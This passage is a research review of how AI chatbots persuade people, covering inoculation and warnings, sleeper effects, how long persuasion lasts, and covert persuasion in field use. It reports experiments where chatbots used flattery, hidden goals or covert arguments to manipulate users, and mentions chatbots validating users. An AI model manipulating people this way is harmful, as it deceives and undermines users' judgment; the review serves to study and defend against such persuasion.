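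No one appears to have published an experiment in which people received a warning and a refuted argument before talking with an AI that tried to persuade them. The closest tests inoculate people against persuasion techniques rather than specific arguments.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot used one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring one brand. Beforehand, one group read a briefing on these patterns, and another read the briefing and wrote an example of one pattern. The writing exercise resembles *Bad News*, where players practise manipulation.

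People in the control group followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who were briefed and 59.3% for people who were briefed and did the writing exercise. Neither difference from the control group was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073 for both), but each group had only 30 people. Averaging the two briefed groups gives a reduction of 12 percentage points, with a z of about 3. That comparison was not planned in advance, so it does little more than justify a larger experiment.

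Warnings during the conversation worked better. In another group, an animated dog barked and asked people to reflect whenever a classifier detected one of the patterns, and compliance fell to 53.7%. Half of the control group chose a more expensive hotel with worse ratings, compared with 13% of the group with the dog. Yet the group with the dog was no more likely to flag manipulative messages or report noticing manipulation. This fits poorly with the persuasion-knowledge account, in which people recognize manipulation before they resist it. Perhaps a brief interruption is enough to make people check the price.

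*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. The tutorial includes some examples of manipulation, and players produce persuasive messages about losing weight. Afterwards, 274 participants talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason or recommended a hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% compared with a video about the history of AI. If half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), the payments weren't real, and higher scores on an AI literacy scale didn't explain the effect.

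Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested a full inoculation in which AI wrote the defence. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, they had a language model write articles rebutting common myths about American elections. They assigned 4,293 registered voters to read either one of these articles or an article about remote work, and then a persuasive article, written by a person, in favour of the myth. On a 10-point scale, belief in the myth rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among those who had read about remote work and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read the inoculation, so the treatment mainly kept belief from rising. Articles that people had reviewed worked no better than those used without human review.

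Komissarov proposes inoculating people against being misled by AI. Students would work with a chatbot until it misled them, for example by inventing a source or flattering a bad idea, and would learn from the experience when to trust it. Komissarov describes this as untested.

Smith and colleagues built a tool that identifies manipulative tactics during a conversation. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had a harmful goal, such as steering them into risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, this group could see which replies used a tactic, what the tactic was and which hidden motive it might serve. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points in the control group.

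That is a larger reduction than any of the advance warnings achieved, but the tool displayed the chatbot's own record, made before each reply, of which tactic it planned to use. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance, and the humans agreed only moderately with each other. An independent browser tool would not have the chatbot's record, so it would first need a reliable way to identify tactics from the text.

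Inoculating people against a chatbot is also harder than inoculating them against an article. An inoculation against the claim about jobs may fail if the chatbot responds to the resident's objection by switching to trade or tourism. Umbrella protection would help, but most of the evidence for it comes from studies in which the persuader couldn't adapt.

To test whether inoculation also protects people against new arguments, researchers could assign them to read an unrelated text, a forewarning, or the same forewarning with two refuted arguments. Everyone would then talk with the same persuasive chatbot, but in half of the conversations the researchers would bar it from using the two refuted arguments. If, in those conversations, the attitudes of people who had read the refutations changed less than those of people who had read only the forewarning, the protection would extend to new arguments.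 Based on the spread of attitudes in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, researchers would need about 660 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra 3 points of resistance.

### What warnings do to good arguments

A warning may make people resist a chatbot's corrections as well as its falsehoods, because chatbots use much the same means to deliver both. DiGiuseppe and Robison have the most direct evidence. Their chatbot was instructed to be truthful and aimed to correct misconceptions. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning. So about 12 in every 100 people kept a false belief that they would otherwise have dropped, assuming the economists are right that it is false. The warning also slightly reduced general trust in AI chatbots and people's willingness to let an AI challenge their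 views again.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in their tutorial, which reduced persuasion by the charity's chatbot as well as by the one that asked for money for nothing. There are some signs that the tutorial helped people distinguish between the two. Among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did (71.81 dollars against 62.54) and less to the other chatbot (43.18 against 60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the groups were small.

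Other results are more reassuring. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, average belief in true claims stayed between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five conditions. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warnings. However, someone can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a sound argument from a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect of warnings on beneficial persuasion to future work.

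Whether an indiscriminate warning is worthwhile depends on how often chatbots mislead people. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the standard GPT-4o moved belief by about 12 points when it promoted a theory and 13 when it argued against one. Suppose an indiscriminate warning halved both effects, and that 10 conversations in every 100 promoted a theory while 90 argued against one. The warning would spare the 10 people about 6 points of false belief each, or 60 in total. The other 90 would lose about 6.5 points of correction each, or 585 in total. With these effect sizes, the warning would reduce false belief overall only if more than 52% of conversations promoted a theory.

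This counts against a permanent warning on every chatbot, and in favour of disclosures that appear only where someone has instructed the chatbot to persuade. But a health service that uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination would have to display such a disclosure too, and in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the disclosure judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. Disclosure also relies on operators to report their instructions honestly, and those who intend to deceive have the most reason not to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

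Most of these experiments can't measure the trade-off, because their chatbots argued only for accurate conclusions or only for harmful ones. Smith and colleagues tested only a harmful chatbot, so a tool that made people reject all advice would have scored just as well. To measure the trade-off, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for a true claim or a false one, with or without a warning. A warning that cut persuasion by 6 points for false claims and 1 point for true ones would be making people more discerning, while one that cut both by 6 would only be making them harder to persuade.

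## The sleeper effect and how long AI persuasion lasts

When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a chatbot's intent, they measured attitudes right after the conversation. A month later, some of those people might remember the arguments for the policy but forget the disclosure. The persuasion that the disclosure had reduced could then return, which would be a sleeper effect.

### From army films to failed replications

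Hovland's team showed American soldiers a propaganda film and asked for their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. As Kumkale and Albarracín recount in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), the gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and soldiers who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. This reversed the usual pattern, in which persuasion fades.

Hovland suggested, among other explanations, that the soldiers at first discounted the film because they distrusted its source, then forgot the source sooner than the content. But when he and Walter Weiss tested this in 1951, most participants could still name the source. They therefore proposed that people keep both memories but lose the link between them. In a 1953 book, Hovland and two co-authors wrote that people may "remember what was said without thinking about who said it".

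Later researchers used the term "sleeper effect" for two different patterns. Suppose people who have read nothing about a planned runway rate it 40 out of 100. People who read an article by an independent economist rate it 52 at first and 46 later. Others read the same article but learn that the airport paid for it, and they rate it 42 at first. If their rating stays at 42, the gap between the two groups of readers shrinks from 10 points to 4, but only because the first group's rating fell. This is a relative sleeper effect. If their rating rises to 46 while people who read nothing stay at 40, the distrusted article has gained influence, which is an absolute sleeper effect.

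A rise isn't always a sleeper effect, either. If readers of the airport article had started at 35 and climbed back to 40, the article would have stopped backfiring without persuading them.

The relative effect was common, but the absolute effect was very hard to find. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) cites an unpublished 1971 review that found little evidence of the absolute effect in 13 experiments. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald then tested for it seven times, with 656 people in total, and never found it. By 1973, two other reviewers had concluded that researchers would do better to assume there was no effect.

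Charles Gruder and colleagues replied in 1978 that a fair test has to meet four conditions:

1. The message is persuasive on its own.
2. The discounting cue completely cancels that persuasion at first.
3. The cue and the message come apart in people's memory.
4. This happens soon enough that the message still has some effect.

Gruder's team found sleeper effects when their experiments met these conditions and none when they didn't.

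### Whether the cue has to come last

Gruder's team also had participants read an article before learning that it was wrong, whereas most earlier researchers had identified the untrustworthy source before the message.

Pratkanis and colleagues tested whether this order matters. In 16 computer experiments, students read a series of short messages about consumer products or public policy and gave their opinions after varying delays within the same session. Five of 26 tests for an absolute sleeper effect were significant, and in four of those the cue had followed the message. The average standardised effect was tiny either way, at 0.065 when the cue came after the message and −0.016 when it came before or with it. Three times, the team obtained a significant result and then failed to replicate it.

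Their 17th experiment used a much longer delay. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined its main points. In a note, the magazine's editor told them that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Six weeks later, an interviewer phoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Among students who had read the note after the article, agreement with the article had risen by about 0.30 standard deviations. Among those who had read the note first, agreement had fallen slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. Only 8.4% of the students who had read the article could still say what the note contained.

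This is the best demonstration of the effect, but it comes from only one topic. Gruder's team had also tried an article about allowing drivers to turn right at a red light, and it produced no sleeper effect.

Pratkanis and colleagues explain the results by differential decay. They treat the message and the cue as opposing messages that both lose influence over time. If the two are about equally strong at first and the cue fades faster, persuasion rises. When the cue comes first, readers are more likely to argue with the message while reading, so it never has its full effect. They also tend to remember the message and the cue as a unit.

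### What the pooled evidence shows

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports, including 12 of the 17 experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues. They calculated how opinions changed between the first measurement after the message and a later one.

| What people received | Data sets | Change in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with a credible source | 47 | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
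| Message alone | 17 | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Message with a discounting cue | 72 | +0.08 | +0.03 to +0.13 |
| No message | 13 | +0.08 | −0.02 to +0.20 |

Agreement with discounted messages rose slightly, but it rose just as much among people who had received no message. On average, then, there is only a relative sleeper effect, meaning that messages from credible sources lost influence over time while discounted messages didn't.

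As theory predicts, agreement rose more when the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about it, for example because they read the message twice or the issue affected them. Under these conditions, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, significantly more than among people who had received no message.

The type of cue seemed to matter too. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer that the message was false, compared with 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. But the disclaimers always came after the message, so timing may explain much of this difference. When researchers revealed an untrustworthy source after the message, the rise was 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

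Kumkale and Albarracín also found support for Gruder's second condition. Agreement rose more later when the cue had left less persuasion at first. For every additional 0.1 standard deviations of initial persuasion, the later rise was about 0.05 smaller. Noise alone would produce some of this pattern, because both figures depend on the same first measurement. If that measurement is too low by chance, initial persuasion looks smaller and the later rise looks larger. Such errors were probably common, since the typical experiment gave a discounting cue to only 27 people.

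### When people remember the source and forget the argument

People often don't forget a source faster than an argument, though the classic explanations assume they do. For example, many people remember that a doctor recommended a supplement long after forgetting why.

*How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) tested this reversed version. In two of its three experiments, students read two advertisements for a fictitious party in a student election, one about its policies and one about its candidates. Some read strong arguments, such as financial support for students with good grades, from candidates who lacked credibility. Others read weak arguments, such as installing cameras to show the queue at the registrar's office, from credible candidates.

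The researchers also directed students' attention to either the arguments or the candidates, for example by having them read one of the advertisements twice. Strong arguments from low-credibility candidates gained support over time when students focused on the arguments, as in the traditional sleeper effect, while weak arguments from credible candidates gained support when students focused on the candidates. The delay was about 45 minutes in the student-election experiments and two weeks in the third experiment, which used a different topic.

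The reversed sleeper effect might apply to chatbots better than the original, because it doesn't require anyone to distrust them. Someone who regards a chatbot as an expert could notice that its case for a tax cut is weak, but later remember only that the chatbot argued for it.

### Whether people discount a message from an AI

The traditional sleeper effect requires people to discount a message at first, and learning that an AI wrote it does little to make them discount it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They showed 1,601 Americans one message each and randomly attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody.

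Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, so they hadn't ignored the label. But the label called the AI an expert, which may have made the message more persuasive.

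The same is true in conversation. The plain AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made no measurable difference. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which a dialogue was about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent is a better candidate for a discounting cue, since it cut persuasion by 6.8 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But disclosure doesn't always reduce persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Compared with the standard instructions, telling 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference to how much the conversations reduced belief, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. The researchers designed the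 experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

The two disclosures differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also saw that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, and they knew that a campaign was behind it. Concealment may bother people more than an open attempt to persuade. The subject could matter too, because a chatbot can offer people who distrust it strong evidence when it argues against a false theory.

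In *Just the Facts*, telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning was the only change to its instructions that substantially weakened the effect. This suggests that people were responding to the arguments and not simply deferring to an AI. The instruction also roughly created the starting conditions for the reversed sleeper effect: a weak case made by a source that many people consider knowledgeable. If belief in the conspiracy theories kept falling over the following weeks among the 129 people in this group, but not among people who had talked with an AI about something else, that would mean the group had forgotten how weak the case was and remembered who made it.

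### AI against expert human persuaders

Gruder's fourth condition is that the message still has some influence when the cue fades. The longest follow-up of AI persuasion comes from four experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

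In the attitude experiments, the AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to use facts and evidence. They competed against four groups of people:

| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
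| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching raised their persuasive effect by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

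The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. When they limited it to about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds, roughly matching the debaters, it was as persuasive as they were (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can provide, although the limits changed the length, speed and content of its replies together.

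Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A false claim that people don't recognise can't serve as a discounting cue for the sleeper effect unless someone else points it out.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

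### How much persuasion is left later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again. About two-thirds of those in the attitude experiments (2,782 people) responded. Their conversations had taken place 5 to 10 months earlier, with a median of 10 months.

The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. Only the remaining AI effect was statistically significant. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments, but people who had talked with an AI returned at a similar rate to people who had talked with a human.

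These figures don't show that persuasion by AI fades more slowly than persuasion by humans. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, but the estimate of the humans' remaining effect is compatible with anything from −1.1 to 1.9 points. If the humans had also kept 14%, about 1 point would remain, well within that range. The AI's effect may have been larger months later only because it was larger to begin with.

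More of the effect persisted in experiments with shorter follow-ups. In the first *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in participants' chosen conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the reduction hadn't faded after two months.

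The conspiracy effect lasted better over two months than the policy effect did over one, so delay alone can't explain the difference. The subject matter probably explains much of it. Someone who learns that a conspiracy theory is false may never hear a good argument for it again, while someone a chatbot persuades to support a congestion charge may keep hearing good reasons to oppose it from friends and newspapers. The participants in the conspiracy experiment had also chosen the theory and explained why they believed it, so they had probably thought harder about the model's answers. Kumkale and Albarracín note that persuasion tends to last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments. To separate these explanations, researchers could have people choose and explain a policy opinion in the same way, then follow both kinds of belief over the same period.

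Elections are a particularly difficult case because voters keep hearing from both sides. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and followed up their American participants. In the American experiment, a conversation with a model that supported Kamala Harris immediately raised the share of people who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and one with a model that supported Donald Trump raised his share by 1.4 points. It is hard to measure whether effects this small last. The margin of error for the Harris estimate was about 0.9 points, so if a third of the effect (0.7 points) survived, a follow-up of the same size could not reliably distinguish it from zero.

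The policy results also suggest that persuasion doesn't fade at a constant rate. If it did, the *Levers* figures would imply that about 1% of the effect remained after five months and practically none after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. The two studies used different models and issues, but the most likely pattern is that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

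### A warning that fades faster than the message

Differential decay can be written as a simple formula. If a conversation would move attitudes by M points without a warning, and a warning at first removes C of those points, then the remaining persuasion after t weeks is

P(t) = M × exp(−t/a) − C × exp(−t/b)

Here a and b are the lifetimes of the message and the warning, the number of weeks each takes to fall to 37% of its original strength. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, M was about 13 and C was 6.8, so persuasion starts at about 6.2 points.

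At first, the message's effect falls by M/a points a week, while the fading warning adds back C/b points a week. Persuasion rises only if C/b is larger than M/a, which is the same as a/b being larger than M/C. With these figures, M/C is 1.9, so the message has to last more than 1.9 times as long as the warning.

Suppose the message has a lifetime of four weeks and the warning a lifetime of one week. Persuasion then rises from 6.2 points to 7.6 after a week, and falls to 4.7 after four. These lifetimes are illustrative. Four weeks is close to what the *Levers* follow-up implies, but there is no evidence about how quickly people forget a warning about a chatbot. Assuming a constant rate of decay is also a simplification.

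The warning may instead stop people from accepting the arguments. In that case, there would be no hidden persuasion to emerge later, and the 6.2 points would fade at the same rate as the persuasion in the group without a warning.

| Weeks after the conversation | No warning | Warning that fades faster | Warning that blocks acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
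| 2 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The gap between the warned and unwarned groups shrinks under both explanations, so a relative sleeper effect can't distinguish them, but the ratio between the groups can. If the warning blocks acceptance, persuasion in the warned group stays at 48% of persuasion in the unwarned group. If the warning fades faster, that percentage rises from 48% to 97% within four weeks.

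The older research suggests that a warning before a conversation will mostly keep people from accepting the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the disclosure first, an order that hasn't reliably produced sleeper effects, and they reported arguing back more. A banner also stayed on the screen throughout. In a 1972 experiment that Kumkale and Albarracín include, the message repeated the name of its untrustworthy source 22 times, and persuasion fell over the following weeks.

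A sleeper effect is more likely when people learn of a source's bias after receiving its message, for example when a newspaper reveals that a helpful chatbot was working for a lobby group. The second conversation in the experiments where GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories came close to this, but it also rebutted the false claims and, in the first experiment, left belief below its starting level. If belief later returned to that level, the correction would have faded, but the original message would not have produced a net increase in belief. To count as an absolute sleeper effect, belief would have to rise above its starting level, and by more than in a control group.

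No published experiment appears to have measured attitudes again weeks after an AI label or a warning about a chatbot, so the sleeper effect remains untested with AI speakers. Researchers could test it by disclosing a chatbot's intent to some people before the conversation and to others afterwards, then comparing both groups with people who get no disclosure and people who have a neutral conversation. If support for the chatbot's position rose between the first measurement and a later one in either disclosure group, and by more than in the neutral group, that would be an absolute sleeper effect.

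If a warning blocks acceptance, the table implies a gap of 2.5 points between the warned and unwarned groups after four weeks. Given the spread of attitudes in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the test would need about 950 people per group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Researchers would also have to wait until after the last measurement to tell participants what the study was about, because that explanation is itself a discounting cue.

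## Assigned conversations and ordinary use

In nearly all experiments on AI persuasion, participants talked with a persuasive chatbot because researchers had assigned them to one and paid them for their time. This is assigned exposure, meaning that people can't avoid the message. Outside an experiment, they can ignore a chatbot, change the subject or never bring up politics.

Hovland (1959) dealt with the same problem in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*. Laboratory experiments often changed many people's opinions, while surveys of voters during election campaigns suggested that the mass media changed very few. Hovland argued that these findings don't contradict each other, because the two kinds of study observe persuasion under different conditions. Everyone in an experiment receives the message, whereas a campaign mostly reaches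 people who already agree with it. Experimenters also tend to pick topics on which opinions are easy to change, while survey researchers ask about things people care about more, such as which party to vote for. And experimenters usually measure opinions soon after the message, while survey researchers may do so weeks later.

Topic and delay matter with AI speakers too. Conversations moved attitudes to policies by about 10 points in the *Levers* experiments, but votes by only 1 or 2 points in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues. The units differ, but votes are clearly harder to move than policy attitudes. In the contest with expert humans, most of the AI's effect had disappeared about ten months later.

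### Selective exposure

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose messages that fit what one already believes. Someone who opposes the runway may read the residents' newsletter and throw away the airport's leaflet. The leaflet then reaches fewer opponents, and it can't change many readers' minds because most of them already want the runway.

To study what people choose to read or discuss, researchers have to let participants choose. In the experiments for *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), participants saw a ranked list of ten articles on a subject such as immigration or vaccination and decided which one to click. Chatbot experiments rarely offer such a choice. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) acknowledges that its findings depended on people's willingness to engage with a chatbot that defied partisan expectations.

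Field experiments on political campaigns show that little of a message's effect may remain once people are free to ignore it. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 such experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections.

### From one conversation to a population

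The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, and then they accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this to AI and point out that nearly all earlier studies had measured only acceptance. Splitting reception into exposure and attention gives a simple formula:

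average effect in the population = chance of exposure × chance of attention if exposed × effect on those who pay attention

Suppose a company adjusts its chatbot to argue for the runway whenever someone mentions the airport. Over a year, 20% of residents mention the airport to it, and half of those read the argument. If the argument moves its readers by 8 points, the average effect across all residents is 0.2 × 0.5 × 8, or 0.8 points. A laboratory experiment with the same chatbot would find an effect of about 8 points, because every participant assigned to the conversation would be shown the argument, and nearly all would read it because they were paid to take part.

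Researchers can't simply use a laboratory result as the formula's last term, because the people who pay attention in ordinary life may differ from those in the experiment. The laboratory figure will be too high if most readers already agree, and it may be too low if they came looking for advice. The formula also leaves out anything readers pass on to their neighbours.

When Chen and colleagues assigned people to talk to a chatbot or see existing campaign material, the two were about equally persuasive. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for immigrants' access to education and benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.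 Including the cost of reaching people, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and traditional methods $100, but that traditional methods were much easier to scale up. Newer models persuade better, which would lower the chatbot's cost per voter, but it would still be difficult to get voters to talk to it.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The most direct test of ordinary use so far is a field experiment from November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first had a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

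Including the third group was a good decision because, without it, a weak result for the covert chatbot might have meant only that opinions on this policy were hard to change.

One open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a policy question with two possible answers. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point. That is about a tenth of the open conversation's effect in standard deviations and about a twentieth in percentage points.

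The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a standard error of √(2/1,050), or 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% interval for covert persuasion then runs from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow it. Even the upper end is only a third of the effect of the open conversation, and because the interval includes zero, the covert chatbot may have had no effect.

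Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. Kalla's study is the best available evidence on chatbots with a hidden agenda on a single policy, and it supports the conclusion in that case. How far the conclusion extends to other subjects depends on why the covert chatbot had so little effect.

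### Why the covert chatbot achieved so little

The two averages fit very different explanations. The topic may rarely have come up. If a covert argument were as effective as the open conversation and its effect lasted, an average shift of 0.034 would mean that only about 9% of participants had heard one. The same chatbot could then be very influential on subjects that people discuss with it every day. At the other extreme, everyone might have heard the arguments several times and taken almost no notice, in which case covert persuasion would be weak whatever the subject.

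The conversation logs can help to separate them if researchers compare people who brought up an economic policy with people in the unmodified group who brought up the same one. People who bring up a policy with a chatbot probably care about it more than others do, so comparing them with the rest of their own group would be misleading.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because it came at the end. Suppose each person in the covert group heard one argument at a random point in the eight weeks, and its effect faded with a lifetime of four weeks, roughly what the *Levers* follow-up implies. On average, the share of the effect left at the end would be

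(4/8) × (1 − exp(−8/4)) = 0.43

An argument as strong as the open conversation would then leave an effect of 0.16 standard deviations. On these assumptions, the result would mean that about 22% of participants had heard such an argument, rather than 9%.

Secrecy in itself is an unlikely explanation, because hiding the goal should have helped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people resist more when they know what a chatbot is trying to do. But secrecy limits how much a chatbot can say, since a user who wants help with a spreadsheet would notice if it included 25 facts about tariffs. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage over expert humans largely to the amount of information it provided, so a covert chatbot loses much of that advantage.

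### When people ask for advice

It is hard for a chatbot to influence people's views on an economic policy when they already have an opinion about it. People are probably more open to influence when they want advice, and in those cases they start the conversation themselves.

*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such advice with about 4,000 Americans. Some of them talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. They mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. A few minutes of advice can therefore affect behaviour in ways that a question about economic policy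 wouldn't measure. Because the researchers assigned these conversations too, the trial doesn't show how often people seek such advice.

Some people also start political conversations with chatbots themselves, by asking for advice. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots have recommended candidates. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares chatbots with voting advice applications, the online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and argues that chatbots are more likely to reach voters who lack political information. Those voters may also be easier to influence. In the search experiment by Xu and colleagues, AI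 summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic.

People may resist an AI less than they resist a person on everyday matters. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were more persuaded. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless.

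Chen and colleagues found nothing similar on immigration, where a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or an AI. The topics may explain the difference. People might defend their views on immigration against anyone, but defend their views on morning exercise only when they think they might win. If so, Hovland's point about topics matters even more when the speaker is an AI, and political experiments may understate how much a chatbot influences everyday choices.

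### Small shifts among many users

One percentage point of 100 million users would be a million people, and some elections are closer than that. The covert effect is too small for an experiment of this size to measure properly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 13,600 people per group, or fewer if it adjusted for earlier attitudes.

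But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed. If the public were evenly split and one person in a hundred on each side switched, many people would have changed their minds, but overall support would stay the same. To change overall support, a chatbot has to push everyone in the same direction. It can then convert only the half of the public that disagrees with it, so a 1-point shift in that half changes overall support by half a point.

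There is some evidence that competing chatbots lean the same way, which would make their effects less likely to cancel out. Röttger and colleagues found very similar political biases in eight models. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70% of the time, but only about 34% when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. The chatbots showed no clear bias in advice on recipes or home heating. A shared preference for existing policies wouldn't consistently help one party, but it could make any reform a little harder.

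*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) discusses embedded biases of this sort under the heading "manufactured consensus". It also describes chatbots' tendency to validate their users and reinforce what they already believe, which works against consensus. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would leave each side more confident in its own position. Experiments in which the chatbot always opposes the user can't show how these two tendencies combine.

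### Campaign texts and the missing effects

A campaign can contact voters first instead of waiting for them to ask about politics. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of American campaigns tried this before the 2026 midterm elections by giving chatbots approved material and having them text voters. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

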